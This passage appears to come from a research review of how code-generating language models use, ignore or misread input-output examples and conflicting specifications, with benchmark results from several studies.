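The failures also clustered by family. Qwen3.8-27B switched on all six sets of inputs in every run for nine families, and never switched for three. So whether it used the examples depended mainly on their subject, and much less on their particular numbers.

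Even so, the outputs had a large effect on this model. It followed rule B in 70.3% of instances when Liang and colleagues showed it the three inputs with their outputs, but in only 21.1% when they showed it the inputs alone, a difference of 49.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 30.3 to 67.5). If capable models simply ignored examples, removing the outputs would not have changed the result this much.

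### Removing or falsifying the outputs

To test the effects of inputs and outputs separately, the same researchers took 710 tasks from the ordinary benchmarks HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, removed any examples from the descriptions, and wrote four prompts for each task. One had only the description. The other three added the same inputs with correct outputs, with wrong outputs of the same type, or with no outputs. *CodeMind* lacked this comparison for the student records, where the input alone might have been enough.

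The hidden tests left out every input that had appeared in a prompt. The table gives pass@1 on MBPP+, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Description only | Inputs only | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.3% | 69.0% | 73.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 60.4% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.2% | 68.6% | 76.1% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.2% | 76.2% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
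| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.9% | 74.5% | 79.5% | 47.4% |

Complete examples raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 8.6 points, and inputs alone raised it by 3.6. Across the five models, inputs alone produced between a quarter and just over half of the gain from complete examples. Adding the outputs raised scores by a further 3.5 to 7.5 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero for every model. A study that compared only prompts with and without examples could not have separated the effect of the inputs from that of the outputs.

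Wrong outputs had a much larger effect on the two strongest models. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 79.5% with correct outputs to 47.4% with wrong ones, far below its score with no example. Special-casing explains very little of this drop. A program that special-cased the wrong examples would pass the hidden tests, which exclude those inputs, but fail the complete test suite, which includes them. Qwen3.8-27B scored almost the same on both, at 47.4% and 46.2%, so the wrong outputs must have changed how the programs treated other inputs.

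Wrong outputs hardly changed the scores of the two weakest models. DeepSeek-Coder scored 60.8% with wrong outputs and 60.4% with no example. Work on classification found a similar difference between small and large models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that larger models could adopt reversed labels, such as "negative" for a positive review, while smaller ones tended to keep the words' usual meanings. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models that saw reversed labels on film reviews gave the reversed answer only about half the time, roughly what guessing would produce.

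A model's sensitivity to wrong outputs does not prove that it understands correct ones. The fall in accuracy shows that the altered outputs influenced the program, but those outputs did not have to fit any sensible rule, so the model may not have inferred one. The fall also partly reflects the preference for following tests when they conflict with the description. Paired switching avoids both problems because each set of outputs fits the description and follows a definite rule.

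On LiveCodeBench, showing correct outputs with the example inputs did not clearly improve accuracy over showing the inputs alone. The difference ranged from −2.3 to +1.5 points across the five models, and every interval included zero. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was +5.1 points in one run and −2.9 in another. Some of this variation is noise, even though the models always generated the most probable next token. In two earlier runs with identical prompts, Qwen3.6-27B solved 69 and 73 of the 175 problems, and its answers matched word for word on only 44.

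The most likely reason for the missing gain is that contest statements already define the required output in detail, so the hard part is finding an algorithm. The examples evidently affected Qwen3.8-27B, since wrong outputs lowered its score on these problems from 54.1% to 43.4%. Accuracy can therefore mislead, because it can rise when a model has learned only the format and stay level when the model has read the example correctly but did not need it.

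### Tests that catch errors and tests that guide a program

If models used examples as a careful programmer would, one might expect better tests to lead to better programs. Liang and colleagues examined this with 180 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each task, they collected faulty programs and measured how many failed at least one test in each set of three. They then chose one set that many of the faulty programs failed, one that few failed, and one at random, keeping the sets similar in length.

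They checked the sets on a separate collection of faulty programs. The strong sets caught 92.3% of these, the weak sets 62.0% and the random sets 91.3%. The difference between strong and weak was 30.3 points, but it made no measurable difference to the programs that models wrote with these tests in the prompt:

| Model | No tests | Weak tests | Random tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69.4% | 74.4% | 77.2% | 75.6% |
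| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 61.1% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.8% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.1% | 83.3% | 82.8% | 82.8% |

Having some tests helped by about four to eight points, but strong tests were at most 1.1 points better than weak ones and sometimes slightly worse. The intervals include an advantage of up to five points for strong tests, so the result does not prove that the two kinds are equally useful.

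A test can be good at catching errors without adding information to the description. For example, `largest_index([3, 8, 5]) → 1` catches a program that returns the largest value instead of its position, or the position of the smallest value, but the description already rules out both mistakes. The description leaves open only which position to return when the largest value is tied, and this test doesn't settle that because its list has no tie.

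The faulty programs may also have been the wrong kind, since all but four of the 1,236 in the second collection were correct solutions with one small edit, such as a changed comparison or boundary. Models misread descriptions in other ways, and tests that expose those misreadings might be more useful in a prompt.

Tests that check finished code should be chosen for their ability to catch errors. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026), for example, selects tests for training models by reinforcement learning and keeps only those that expose faulty programs. Tests in a prompt need instead to distinguish between the programs the model might plausibly write.

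Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, select examples in this way. Their system has no description and must recover a hidden function from inputs and outputs alone. It samples candidate programs from a language model and asks for the output on the input that should tell it most about which candidate is right. Each candidate gives one definite output, so the expected information from an input *x* is

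`information(x) = −(sum over outputs y of p(y) × log₂ p(y))`

where *p*(*y*) is the weighted share of candidates that return *y*. In the TiCoder example, where 60 of 100 programs for `largest_index` return the first index and 40 the last, the input with a tie is worth about 0.97 bits if all the programs have equal weight.

On CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions, this method beat an agent that chose its own inputs for five of the six models. The largest improvement was from 11.3% to 33.2%. Choosing inputs at random within the same system gave similar accuracy but took more questions, so the choice of inputs was not the main reason for the improvement. Much of it probably came from running the candidates and discarding those that contradicted an answer, as TiCoder does.

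Chan and Cotterell also found that the largest group of candidates that behaved alike was correct far less often than its share of the total suggested. This is a problem for any method that relies on sampling, because if every candidate reflects the same default reading, no input will distinguish between them.

### Testing frontier models

The paired experiment covers only part of what current models can do. None of its models has more than 27 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off reasoning mode in the three newer Qwen models, which therefore had to write the program without first working through the examples. The strongest public models are far more capable and normally reason before answering.

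They may well switch almost every time. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always followed the visible tests when they conflicted with the description. But the description in that experiment mentioned the disputed detail, such as which tied item to choose, which could have drawn the model's attention to it. In the paired experiment the description does not mention the detail, so the model has to notice it in the outputs.

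Reasoning would probably help, since a model could compare each output with its first interpretation. However, *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, when given one example, did worse with reasoning on than off in some tests of character-level tasks, such as recognising palindromes. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) also makes a theoretical case that written reasoning can sometimes interfere with inferring a rule. A replication should therefore run the same models with reasoning on and off.

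It would also need many more families of rules. Qwen3.8-27B's switching rate of 65.8% has a confidence interval from 47.5% to 83.1%, and its lead over Qwen3.6-27B could easily be due to chance. Adding more inputs to the same 20 families would not help much, because a model tends to succeed or fail on a whole family. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of families, so halving it would take about 80 families, and reducing it to five points either way would take about 250. Fewer would be enough for a model that almost always switched.

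Liang and colleagues wrote the 20 families themselves, so the families may not resemble the ambiguities in ordinary requests. New families could come from real requests that programmers have interpreted in different ways. They should be unpublished, so that they can't have been in the models' training data. Researchers would first find each model's default reading and then concentrate on tests that require the other rule.

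The examples should also be less helpful, since most users would supply fewer than three inputs that expose the disputed detail. A harder and more realistic prompt would have several ordinary examples and only one with a tie. Finally, the models should write their programs without running them, and a separate condition should let them run the code, so that the effect of reading the examples can be distinguished from the effect of repairing the code.

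## Whether the failures come from inability

A model that contradicts an example may have given it too little weight, as the second view holds, or may have been unable to use it. Using an example takes more than the ability to write code. Suppose a model drafts the first-index program for the running case. To notice that the draft conflicts with the example, it must work out that the draft returns 1 for `[4, 9, 9, 1]`. To fix the draft, it must infer that the expected output, 2, is the last of the tied positions. A model that can do neither will contradict the example however much weight it gives to examples.

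### Tracing what a program does

*CodeMind* uses execution prediction to measure how well models trace code. The table shows how often four of the 13 models predicted the right output.

| Programs | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-4 Turbo | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar | 24.42% | 61.63% | 80.23% | 84.88% |
| ClassEval | 47.25% | 77.50% | 88.25% | 92.50% |
| CRUXEval | 48.13% | 82.63% | 96.93% | 98.50% |
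| HumanEval | 55.56% | 93.21% | 97.56% | 97.56% |
| HumanEval with inserted bugs | 29.30% | 77.71% | 83.44% | 93.63% |

CRUXEval consists of simple generated functions. Avatar's programs have more branches and nested loops, and some loops run more than two million times, which no model could write out step by step. Most input-output examples given in prompts are far easier to trace. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted nearly every output, so inability to trace code can explain few of its failures on similar functions.

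The bottom row is closer to checking a draft, because a model has to trace a faulty program to catch its own mistake. For this test, Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand used HumanEval programs with bugs that people had inserted, and inputs that exposed those bugs. All four models did worse than on the original programs. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by more than 15 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about four.

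Models may also score well partly because the test material is familiar. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess and Devanbu (2026) found that GPT-5.2 predicted 99% of CRUXEval's outputs, but that its accuracy fell by 20% to 24% when they changed the inputs. The DeepSeek-R1 family was less accurate, at 38% to 67%, but more stable. Many models did much worse when a changed input made the program raise an exception. This weakness matters because some programs contradict an example by crashing on it.

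An older study, *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024), suggests why faulty programs are harder for models to trace. The study collected incorrect model-written programs that were plausible enough to pass a weak check, such as a tenth of the EvalPlus tests. Models were given each program and an input, without the task description, and asked for the output. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 often gave the output that a correct program would have returned, in some cases more often than the program's actual output. GPT-4 made this mistake much less often.

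These models had apparently guessed the code's purpose and based their answers on that guess. A familiar interpretation can therefore affect how a model reads code as well as how it writes code. A model that made this error with its own draft would not detect that the draft failed to match the example.

### Whether tracing goes with using examples

If poor tracing were the main reason for contradictions, models should use examples best on the programs they can trace. *CodeMind* allows a rough check because it tests models on the same 564 HumanEval and ClassEval programs in three tasks. Each model had to predict the program's output, write the program from a description with one example, and simplify a needlessly long version of it without changing its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at all three tasks on 80.14% of the programs, and CodeLlama-34b on 15.25%.

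Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand conclude that the tasks measure different abilities, since many successes fall outside the overlap. One can go further by asking how large the overlap would be if success on one task were unrelated to success on the others. It would then be about the product of the three success rates:

`Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.89 ≈ 0.79`

`CodeLlama-34b: 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 0.13`

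The actual overlaps are barely higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a large overlap because it is good at each task, and the figures give little evidence that tracing a program helps a model write it. The comparison is imperfect because the models traced the benchmark's solutions rather than their own drafts, and the product also includes the simplification task. Still, difficulty alone should have produced some association between tracing and writing, since a complicated program is harder both to trace and to write.

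Models can also correct a program that they have traced wrongly. In one bug-fixing task, a function had to return the product of a number's odd digits, which for 5576543 is 5 × 5 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 2625. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed one of the fives and identified the wrong line as the bug, but its repaired program was correct. It probably based the repair on the description and on how such functions are normally written. Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand examined 60 successful repairs by models that had failed all three reasoning tasks on the same program, and attributed 27 to shortcuts in the wording or to lucky guesses.

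Newer models sometimes trace code to check it, even when they could run it. The same researchers searched 2,000 records of coding agents for phrases such as "let me trace" and found signs of such reasoning in 419. This keyword search is crude and could miss checks that were worded differently. In one record, DeepSeek-R1 traced its proposed fix on a small matrix, found that the output would be wrong, and chose another approach before running anything. This kind of check would prevent a model from writing code that contradicts the examples it was given.

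### Judging a program against its description

A model might trace its program correctly and still misjudge whether the result is what the user wanted. Gu and colleagues asked models whether programs met their descriptions, many of which included examples. Half the programs were correct, and the rest were wrong but plausible. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they tended to accept wrong programs. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and didn't show this tendency.

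The paper's opening illustration is a program that should check whether any two strings in a list have the same length. It compares each string with itself, so it returns `True` for every non-empty list. One of the two examples in the description requires `False` for `["a", "bb", "ccc"]`. Tracing a single step of the program on this example is enough to expose the fault, though many of the programs in the study had subtler ones.

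The difficulty of the problems does not explain these errors well, because models were no better at judging programs for problems that they usually solved. GPT-3.5, for instance, accepted a bracket-matching program that only counted the opening and closing brackets, even though the function it wrote itself correctly required each closing bracket to come after its opening one.

Later models made the opposite mistake and rejected correct solutions. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, showed three models the correct solutions to benchmark tasks and asked whether each solution met the task's description. This table gives the share of HumanEval solutions that the models accepted.

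| Request | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 52.4% | 59.1% | 78.0% |
| Judge and explain | 22.0% | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| Judge, explain and fix any fault | 11.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| Describe the requirements and the code separately, then compare | 85.4% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

GPT-4o's acceptance rate ranged from 11.0% to 85.4% for the same programs and descriptions. Its understanding of Python can't have varied that much. Jin and Chen suggest that asking the models for explanations and corrections led them to assume there was something to correct. The prompt in the last row avoids this by having the model write down what the code does before judging it.

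But Jin and Chen used only correct programs in this test, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. The better prompts may have made GPT-4o more lenient without making it more accurate. Still, a wrong verdict is weak evidence of inability, because a different prompt can reverse it. Checking a program against a stated example is also a much narrower task than judging it against a whole description, since only one output has to match.

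### Inferring a rule from examples alone

The clearest way to test whether models can infer rules from examples is to remove the description. The model then has no familiar wording to follow instead of the examples, so if its program still contradicts them, it probably could not find a rule that fits.

Fu, Li and colleagues ran this test in *The First Prompt Counts the Most!* on six models that are now old, five of them small. They took 172 programming tasks, mostly from HumanEval, replaced every function name with `Puzzle`, and supplied three to ten randomly chosen examples. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the six, wrote a program that matched all of its examples in 31% of attempts when given three and 27% when given ten. Its pass@1 was 84% on HumanEval-style prompts that included the description and the original examples.

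About 70% of GPT-4o-mini's programs contradicted at least one example, although the prompt contained little besides the examples. Adding examples made it harder to match all of them, but each one also narrowed down the rule, so a careful person would probably find the rule easier to identify with ten examples than with three.

One task was to add 17 to a number, given the examples 17 → 34, 35 → 52 and −21 → −4. CodeLlama wrote a program that squared the number, subtracted 10 and took the remainder after dividing by 100, which is wrong for all three inputs. Llama 2 wrote an `if` statement for each input and returned 0 for anything else, so its program matched every example without implementing the rule. Llama 2's program agreed better with the examples, but CodeLlama's at least applied a general rule.

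Matching the examples was also only part of the task. Whenever a program matched the existing examples but differed from the intended function, Fu and colleagues added new examples and let the model try again. GPT-4o-mini implemented the intended function in only 16% of attempts. So about half of its programs that matched the first three examples never led to a correct solution.

Li and Ellis found in 2024 that models were poor at inferring programs from examples without special training, but became much better after further training on programs paired with inputs and outputs. Their largest model then solved 82% of a set of text-editing problems, compared with 33% for FlashFill. The training transferred imperfectly, as a smaller model solved 76% of these problems after training on similar ones and 59% after training on an easier set.

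Li and Ellis also tested whether their trained models really used the examples or just guessed likely programs until one happened to fit. For each problem they computed two quantities for a program ρ with inputs *X* and outputs *Y*:

`length without the examples = −log p(ρ)`

`length with the examples = −log q(ρ | X, Y)`

Here *p* is the probability of a program before any examples are given, and *q* is the probability the trained model assigns it given the examples. Probable programs are short. If the model had ignored the examples, *p* should have predicted how many attempts each problem took. But *q* predicted this better, so the examples were changing which programs the model wrote.

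More capable models infer many rules without such training. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) showed models a table before and after a change and asked for a function that would make the same change to other tables. On average, GPT-4o's functions produced 79.7% of the new tables' contents correctly. Two conventional search systems, Foofah and Prose, averaged 57.1% and 47.3%, mainly because each did badly on problems designed for the other.

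Some of GPT-4o's mistakes came from using rules that fitted the example by accident. One task was to collect the last value from each row of a table into a single row. In the example, the table's second column happened to contain 1, 2, 3 and 4. GPT-4o used these numbers as positions in the output, which worked for the example but caused an error on a new table whose second column contained 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The basic prompt also included the new table, so GPT-4o probably had enough information to reject its rule.

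Another task was to extract the year from dates of death. GPT-4o's program returned 2065 for "2-Dec-65" instead of 1965. Zhang and Park attribute this to a lack of common sense, since nobody can have died in the future. But the example in the prompt paired a similar date, "6-Nov-62", with 1962. Python's standard rule for two-digit years places both 62 and 65 in the 2000s. If GPT-4o's program used that rule, it also got the example wrong, and the error came from common date-parsing code rather than from a requirement missing from the prompt.

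Inferring a whole function is also much harder than inferring one detail that a description leaves open. Claude Opus 4.8 could evidently infer such details, given its results on the MBPP conflicts. GPT-4o-mini's 16% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models fail at ordinary requests because they can't infer a rule.

### Running the examples

A system that executes code can do the tracing for the model by running each program on the stated examples. It sends the model any wrong output with the expected one and prompts it for a revised program until every example passes or the system reaches a limit. The model no longer has to detect the mismatch, but it still has to infer the rule behind the examples.

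Whether feedback helps depends on its details. When Gu and colleagues told models only that a program was wrong, the models were usually less likely to repair it than to write a correct program from scratch. Zhang and Park ran GPT-4o's functions on the example table and had a second copy of GPT-4o describe any errors, which raised accuracy from 79.7% to 84.6%. They report 78.6% for a simpler loop without the error descriptions, but that figure must be a mistake, because the simpler loop scored at least 81.3% on each of the five datasets in the average.

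*You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, by Silva and Perera (2026), reports a larger gain. They tested two models on 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, with reasoning effort set to its minimum. They compared an existing system, CodeSIM, with their own, DryRUN. CodeSIM runs each program on the stated examples and has the model trace a failed example to find the fault. DryRUN has no examples and never runs the code. Instead, the model plans its program, improves the plan, invents an input and traces the program on it.

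| Method | Examples in prompt | Runs code | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Yes | No | 40.8% | 60.4% |
| Direct answer | No | No | 46.3% | 62.9% |
| CodeSIM | Yes | Yes | 64.2% | 74.6% |
| DryRUN | No | No | 67.5% | 69.6% |

With the same examples, CodeSIM scored 23.4 points higher than direct answers for GPT-5-mini and 14.2 points higher for Gemini 3 Flash. Much of this gain probably came from planning and repeated attempts rather than from running the examples, since DryRUN did about as well without the examples.

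Silva and Perera's breakdown for GPT-5-mini supports this. Direct answers without examples solved 27.9% of the hard problems. Writing a plan first raised this to 43.2%, and improving the plan twice raised it to 48.6%. Two rounds of tracing then added less than one percentage point, and a final revision of the code brought the total to 53.2%. Reasoning effort was set to its minimum, so the planning prompts may mostly have replaced reasoning that the models would otherwise have done unprompted.

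When answering directly, both models scored slightly higher without examples, but the differences are within the variation between runs. This agrees with the earlier finding that example outputs made no clear difference on contest problems. But when Silva and Perera deleted the examples, they had a language model add descriptions of the input and output formats, so the prompts kept much of what the examples had conveyed about format.

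The records also contain a clear case of inability. One problem required modular division with nine-digit numbers. When GPT-5-mini had to trace a failed example with such numbers, it listed the steps but did not carry them out. It then concluded that the program was wrong, which was already stated in the prompt. In DryRUN, where it could choose its own input for the same problem, it picked 2, 3, 5 and 7 and completed the calculation. So a model that can check its method on small numbers may still be unable to check it on the user's example.

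Running code helped a weaker model much more. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 13 of the 18 easy problems with CodeSIM but only 6 with DryRUN. It often made syntax errors and did not follow the instructions for planning and tracing, so for a model of this kind, running code makes up for an ability it largely lacks.

The loop cannot fix a program that passes every example but follows the wrong rule. CodeSIM accepts such a program immediately because no example fails. Silva and Perera found that, on hard problems, CodeSIM produced more programs that passed the examples but failed the hidden tests than any other method they tried. The agents in SpecBench had a similar weakness on much larger projects.

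The models in Fu and colleagues' study rarely benefited from further examples. The first round produced the great majority of successful programs, in some cases over 95%, even though each later round gave the model new examples that its previous program had failed. These were old models, so the result is better evidence of how the loop can fail than of how often it fails now.

### Tests that models write themselves

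If the stated examples are too few, a model could write and run more tests. It must then predict the right outputs from the description, without a correct program to trace, which is why *DuET* (2026) distinguishes this task from execution prediction. A model that takes "index of the largest value" to mean the first such index will write tests that expect the first index, and its program will pass them.

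Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much such tests help. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs from short requests that left out some rules, and 30 were faulty. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests under several conditions, and the system allowed one round of repair. Separate tests that no model saw determined whether the final programs were correct.

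| What the test writer received | Faulty programs detected | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| No tests written | — | 38% |
| The request | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| The request and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| The request and the full list of rules | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The number of tests mattered much less than the information used to write them. One function had to restrict a number to a range and report an error if the lower limit was above the upper one. Sonnet 4.6's tests caught a missing error check in two of six faulty programs when it was told only to test edge cases, and in all six when it was given the rule. When it was given the rules in an ordinary paragraph, its tests caught 27 of the 30 faulty programs, nearly as many as when the rules were in a list.

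The same model wrote the tests in every row and succeeded once it had the rules, so its failures without them did not come from inability. The models that wrote the programs had not received those rules either, so many of their errors came from missing information. A stated example can supply such information, which is one reason examples helped so much on ClassEval's incomplete descriptions. On eight tasks with complete requests, mainly about algorithms, Haeri and Ghelichi found no faults in 45 programs, so the tests had no faults to detect.

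Tests based on a guess can also make a correct program worse. One function had to omit zero-valued units from durations, so an hour became `1h`. The test writer did not know this rule and expected `1h 0m 0s`, and the repair step changed programs to match. On three other tasks with unusual rules, tests written from the request and an instruction to cover edge cases rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with none for tests based on the rules. A user's own example is valuable partly because its output does not come from the model's guess.

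Current coding agents have the same difficulty in real projects, even when they receive the requirement in words. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a requirement and a program that implemented it, and asked them to write checks that would accept any valid program and reject a faulty one. None succeeded on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Their checks often tested for details of the given program that the requirement did not mention.

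When the researchers supplied a faulty program instead, the success rate fell by 19 to 31 points on the 100 tasks they repeated. Claude Opus 5's checks caught the fault in 66% of these tasks when the model saw a correct program, but in only 33% when it saw the faulty one. An agent that writes its program before its tests is in much the same position, because any misreading in the program can be repeated in the tests.

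### Which failures inability explains

Inability explains many of the contradictions by small and older models. GPT-4o-mini contradicted most sets of examples even when it had no description to follow instead, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could not reliably carry out the steps of a check. Inability also explains many failures on hard contest problems, including many of o3-mini's sample failures and many of the programs that AlphaCode's filter discarded.

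Inability does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 kept one copy of each repeated connection. The model repaired its program once SpecFix had pointed out the failure, so it could infer the rule from the example and write the correct program. Tracing the original program on a short list of connections would have been easier than most CRUXEval problems. However, nothing in the ordinary prompt made the model compare its draft with the example.

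Failing to make that comparison differs somewhat from giving the example little weight, because a model that never checks its draft hasn't favoured the description over the example. In the pyramid task, DeepSeek-V3 did make the comparison but dismissed the difference as rounding, which is much closer to what the second view describes. Feedback from running the code should fix most failures where the model never checked. It may not be enough where the model has already explained away a discrepancy, because it could do so again.

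Qwen3.8-27B's remaining failures in the paired experiment are harder to classify. The model could write both programs, but it may have been unable to infer some of the rules from three examples, especially with reasoning turned off.

Researchers could settle this by asking the model, for each failure, what its program returns on the stated inputs and, in a separate conversation, which of the two rules fits the examples. A wrong answer to either question would point to inability. If the model answered both correctly, it would have had every ability the task required, so it must have failed because it did not check the examples or did not change its program to fit them.

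## Whether models notice and report a conflict

A model that compares its program with an example may find that the specification contradicts itself. For example, the HumanEval task `incr_list` asks for a function that adds 1 to every element of a list. *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) keeps that description but changes the outputs of the examples, so that `[1, 2, 3]` should give `[3, 4, 5]`, although adding 1 to every element gives `[2, 3, 4]`.

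When the description and an example conflict, a model can follow one without comment, follow one and say so, ask the user which is right, or decline to write the program. Pass@1 measures only whether a program passes the grading tests, which follow whichever source the benchmark's designers chose beforehand.

| Response to the altered `incr_list` | Grading tests add 1 | Grading tests add 2 |
|---|---|---|
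| Adds 1 without comment | Pass | Fail |
| Adds 1 and reports the conflict | Pass | Fail |
| Adds 2 without comment | Fail | Pass |
| Adds 2 and reports the conflict | Fail | Pass |
| Asks which is right | Fail, unless someone answers | Fail, unless someone answers |
| Declines | Fail | Fail |

A model that guesses silently gets the same score as one that openly reports its choice, and a model that asks a sensible question can be marked as if it had written a wrong program. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) makes a related objection, that hidden tests settle the decision before anyone consults the user. Its benchmark gives each task two reference programs, one for each defensible reading. Running a model's code shows which reading it follows, and neither reading counts as an error.

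A good measure would record which source the program follows and, separately, whether the model named the right conflict, asked about it or stopped. It would also include specifications with no conflict, because otherwise a model that always reported a conflict would get a perfect score. The wording should not reveal the conflict. In *When Specifications Conflict*, the model that wrote the descriptions was given only one of the two rules at a time, so it could not hint at the other.

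### Altered examples and altered descriptions

Wu and Fard rewrote all 164 HumanEval problems by hand, making inconsistent, ambiguous and incomplete versions of each, along with some that combined these flaws. The prompt let a model either write code or ask clarifying questions. If the model asked questions, GPT-3.5 answered them using the original problem, and the model then wrote its program. Wu and Fard graded the programs with the original tests. The table shows results for two of the five models.

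| Version of the problem | GPT-3.5 asked | GPT-3.5 pass@1 | DeepSeek Coder asked | DeepSeek Coder pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | — | 65.58% | — | 71.78% |
| Inconsistent | 5.84% | 53.25% | 15.03% | 61.59% |
| Ambiguous | 5.84% | 33.77% | 25.97% | 43.29% |
| Incomplete | 31.68% | 27.95% | 48.70% | 45.12% |

The other three models asked questions about 8% to 28% of the inconsistent problems. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder asked far more often about missing information than about contradictions, and Wu and Fard suggest that detecting contradictions takes stronger reasoning. Yet contradictions lowered pass@1 the least. The grading tests still required the function to add 1, so a model that overlooked the altered examples was not penalized.

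Some of the pass rates are also too high. People who checked a sample of the exchanges found that GPT-3.5 had often given models the original requirement when they had not asked for it. This happened in 32.5% to 40.7% of the cases where the four open models asked no question, but in under 1% of such cases for GPT-3.5 itself.

Some of the altered problems had a sensible solution that the tests rejected. Both altered examples for `incr_list` add 2, although Wu and Fard describe them as contradicting each other as well as the description. In a combined version, the description says only that the function increments the elements "by a number", so the examples supply the number and there is no conflict. A model that used the examples properly would add 2 and fail the tests. GPT-3.5's pass@1 on this combined category was 20.39%, and part of the drop may reflect good use of examples.

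Examples also made it hard to write ambiguous problems. Wu and Fard found that shortening "sort the array descendingly" to "sort the array" might not make a clarifying question necessary, since the examples could still show the order. They had to write "descendingly or ascendingly" instead.

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, mostly put the contradictions in the description. They had GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval and MBPP tasks to be incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers reviewed the results, and the team corrected any description that sounded unnatural or lacked the intended fault. Seven models then wrote programs, which had to pass the original tests. These are the pass@1 scores of two of them:

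| Description | GPT-4, HumanEval | GPT-4, MBPP | Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 38.6% | 86.0% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete | 45.1% | 10.4% | 61.1% | 31.2% |
| Ambiguous | 34.8% | 15.6% | 56.1% | 32.8% |
| Contradictory | 6.7% | 8.4% | 8.5% | 14.7% |

Contradiction was the least harmful fault in HumanEvalComm but the most harmful in the study by Larbi and colleagues, probably because of where it was introduced. HumanEvalComm left the correct description in place, while Larbi and colleagues changed the description and kept tests that matched the old one. One changed description calls for the length of a string "in string format". A model that followed it would return the text `'3'` for `'abc'`, but the test requires the number 3. Another calls for the *n* smallest items in a dataset and then for only one to be returned.

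A low score on these tasks means the model did not recover the original request, which may no longer have been in the prompt. Four of the five contradictory HumanEval descriptions that Larbi and colleagues print also lack the original examples, which could have helped the model infer the request. In their summary, they report a loss of 20 to 40 points from faulty descriptions, but Qwen2.5-32B's score on contradictory HumanEval tasks fell by 77.5 points.

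Larbi and colleagues found that 95% of GPT-4's programs for contradictory HumanEval tasks ran without an error, although only 6.7% passed. A user who only checked that the program ran would usually have seen no sign of trouble. The researchers did not count how often models pointed out a problem while writing code.

### Reporting a fault with and without a prompt

A model may recognise a contradiction and still write the program without mentioning it. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li et al., 2025) tested this with 1,800 faulty problems made from HumanEval and MBPP+. Of these, 600 had inserted comments or hints that contradicted what the code should do, and the other 1,200 lacked necessary information. Fifteen models received each problem once as an ordinary request and once with an instruction to check it for errors. The table shows how often the models correctly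 reported an inserted contradiction.

| Model | Ordinary request | Told to check for errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 16% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16% | 44% |
| Average of all 15 models | 28% | 61% |

GPT-4.1 could evidently detect most of the contradictions, but it didn't mention the majority of them unless it was prompted to look. With ordinary requests, it reported missing information about as often on average, at 30% and 26% for the two kinds of deletion. So contradictions were not especially hard to notice in this experiment, unlike in HumanEvalComm.

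The gain from the instruction may be smaller than it appears. Li and colleagues gave the instruction only with faulty problems, so they could not measure how often it led models to report errors in correct ones. In Jin and Chen's experiment, GPT-4o rejected many more correct programs when the prompt also asked for explanations and fixes, and a similar tendency to find fault could have raised Li and colleagues' figures. The contradictions in Li and colleagues' study were in comments and hints rather than input-output examples, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

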